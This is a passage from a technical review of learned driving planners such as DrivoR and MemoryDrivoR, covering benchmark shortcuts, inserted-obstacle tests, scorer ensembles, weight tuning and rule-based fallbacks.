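A planner with no information about current traffic scored 98.3 for avoiding collisions, and 96.1 even without the memories. Cautious driving explains part of this, since a slow car meets fewer other road users in four seconds. The car's initial motion explains most of the rest. When Löwens and colleagues examined cases in which MemoryDrivoR stopped at a red light or a crosswalk, the human driver had usually already begun to brake.

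High collision scores on this test are therefore weak evidence of a learned obstacle penalty. The drivable-area score is more informative, because it drops to 85.6 when the planner has no road information. Replacing the memories with an ordinary HD map gave an overall score of 86.6, so the memories evidently contain useful information beyond the mapped lanes.

The result shows only that NAVSIM can't distinguish well between a planner that reacts to other vehicles and one that doesn't. It doesn't show that the camera-based DrivoR ignores them. DrivoR doesn't seem to have memorised the test locations, since its score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7 in the two-stage test when Löwens and colleagues removed all Pittsburgh scenes from its training data.

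The shortcut stops working once the planner controls the car, because the car's speed and acceleration then result from the planner's earlier decisions. Tests in RealEngine, another photorealistic simulator, show this in 14 NAVSIM scenes. In open loop, MemoryDrivoR scored 87.1 and the camera-based DrivoR scored 86.6. In closed loop, MemoryDrivoR dropped to 72.3, while DrivoR scored 88.2.

Background appearance may provide another shortcut. If drivers in the training data often turned beside a certain kind of building, a network can associate the building with the turn. Simply hiding the background doesn't solve this. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* scaled down image patches according to how much sky, vegetation and building they contained, and DrivoR's two-stage score fell from 46.3 to 42.9. Another method, which learns to subtract background information inside the network, raised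 the average score of each of the six planners tested by 0.3 to 1.0 points. DrivoR gained 0.4 points, which is less than the standard deviation between training runs of at least 1.0.

### Unexpected vehicles and unfamiliar obstacles

Researchers can test whether a planner reacts to an obstacle by adding one that wasn't there when the human drove, so the recorded driver's motion contains no information about it. In RealEngine's 21 safety tests with inserted road users, the camera-based DrivoR scored 53.8 and MemoryDrivoR scored 28.1. The camera images clearly helped, but DrivoR scored much higher in ordinary scenes, at 88.2. The inserted road users may not account for the whole difference, because the safety tests use different scenes from the ordinary ones.

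Bench2Drive is a larger test, with 220 routes that each start from a standstill. Löwens and colleagues trained their own version of DrivoR for it, using simpler labels than NAVSIM's. The table shows the share of routes completed without a violation.

| Situation | Routes | Camera-based DrivoR | MemoryDrivoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins, hard braking and sudden obstacles | 25 | 68.0% | 28.0% |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 30 | 36.7% | 3.3% |
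| Going around an obstacle or borrowing a lane | 45 | 17.8% | 6.7% |

DrivoR did much better when a vehicle cut in or an obstacle appeared suddenly than when it had to go around something. Braking is often enough for a cut-in or a sudden obstacle. Going around something requires the generator to propose a path into another lane, and the scorer to accept that path while rejecting those that clip the obstacle or meet oncoming traffic. Other planners do far better on this benchmark. SimLingo, for example, completed 66.8% of all routes, compared with 30.5% for DrivoR, so these failures are not inherent to camera-based planning.

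These tests mainly change where and when road users appear. Unfamiliar kinds of object, such as a ladder or an overturned trailer, pose a further problem because the scorer's training data may include no trajectory labelled as bad for hitting one. The scorer then has to generalise from similar-looking obstacles. This can fail, as it did when the off-road vehicle planned a path through traffic cones, which were absent from its training data. A learned cost can also indicate obstacles where there are none, as Wulfmeier and colleagues found beyond the range of their demonstrations.

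Broader training data reduces the number of unfamiliar objects only if the labels, whether from annotated boxes or later LiDAR sweeps, include those objects.

### Ensembles, new weights and fallback rules

An ensemble is a group of separately trained scorers, like the 16 cost networks of Triest and colleagues. The selection effect shrinks if the planner uses the highest cost from any member. Suppose each of two scorers has a 0.1% chance of badly underestimating the cost of any given bad candidate. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do so is one in a million. Across 1,000 such candidates, the chance of at least one bad underestimate then falls from 63% with one scorer to 0.1% with two.

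Independence between scorers is as doubtful as independence between candidates. If the second scorer also makes one in ten of the first scorer's errors, the risk is about 10%. Scorers trained on the same recordings share the same missing obstacles, labelling errors and shortcut of relying on the car's motion. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* shows examples in which the car starts from a displaced position and at least four of five separately trained copies of a planner collide. These scenes were picked to illustrate the paper's method, so they don't show how common shared failures are, but agreement among the copies would not have indicated safety in them.

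There is also limited direct evidence from driving that ensembles help. In the off-road trials with the 16 networks, raising the cost of terrain where their outputs differed didn't reduce the number of interventions. Ensemble members trained on different sensors or different kinds of labels should share fewer errors, but they would need more computation and cause more false alarms.

Changing the weights of a scorer's outputs, as Kirby and colleagues did for the two-stage test, takes much less work. It helps only with dangers the scorer already detects, and can otherwise make the choice worse. If the scorer gives 0.99 for staying on the road to a trajectory that leaves it and 0.97 to one that doesn't, increasing that output's weight favours the trajectory that leaves the road. Kirby and colleagues tuned the weights on seven scenes that overlap with the final test, as the benchmark's organisers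 allowed, so the benefit may be smaller in new scenes.

Some planners switch to a rule-based trajectory when the learned one fails a separate check. Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) cite SafetyNet, which does this with a feasibility check. They object that such fallbacks often drive worse than learned models and take expert knowledge to design. A fallback is most useful if its errors differ from the scorer's. This was true of the rule-based lane follower in the bent-road tests, which stayed on the road in cases where the learned predictors failed.

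Rules still depend on the car's information about its surroundings and on whether a safe manoeuvre remains. Even with the true map, PDM-Closed left the drivable area in 9.4% of the displaced starts. Stopping is a simpler fallback, but it can cause a rear-end collision on a motorway, and a check that triggers on every unfamiliar scene will stop the car often. A fallback therefore needs its own closed-loop tests, including cases where the check triggers late or unnecessarily.
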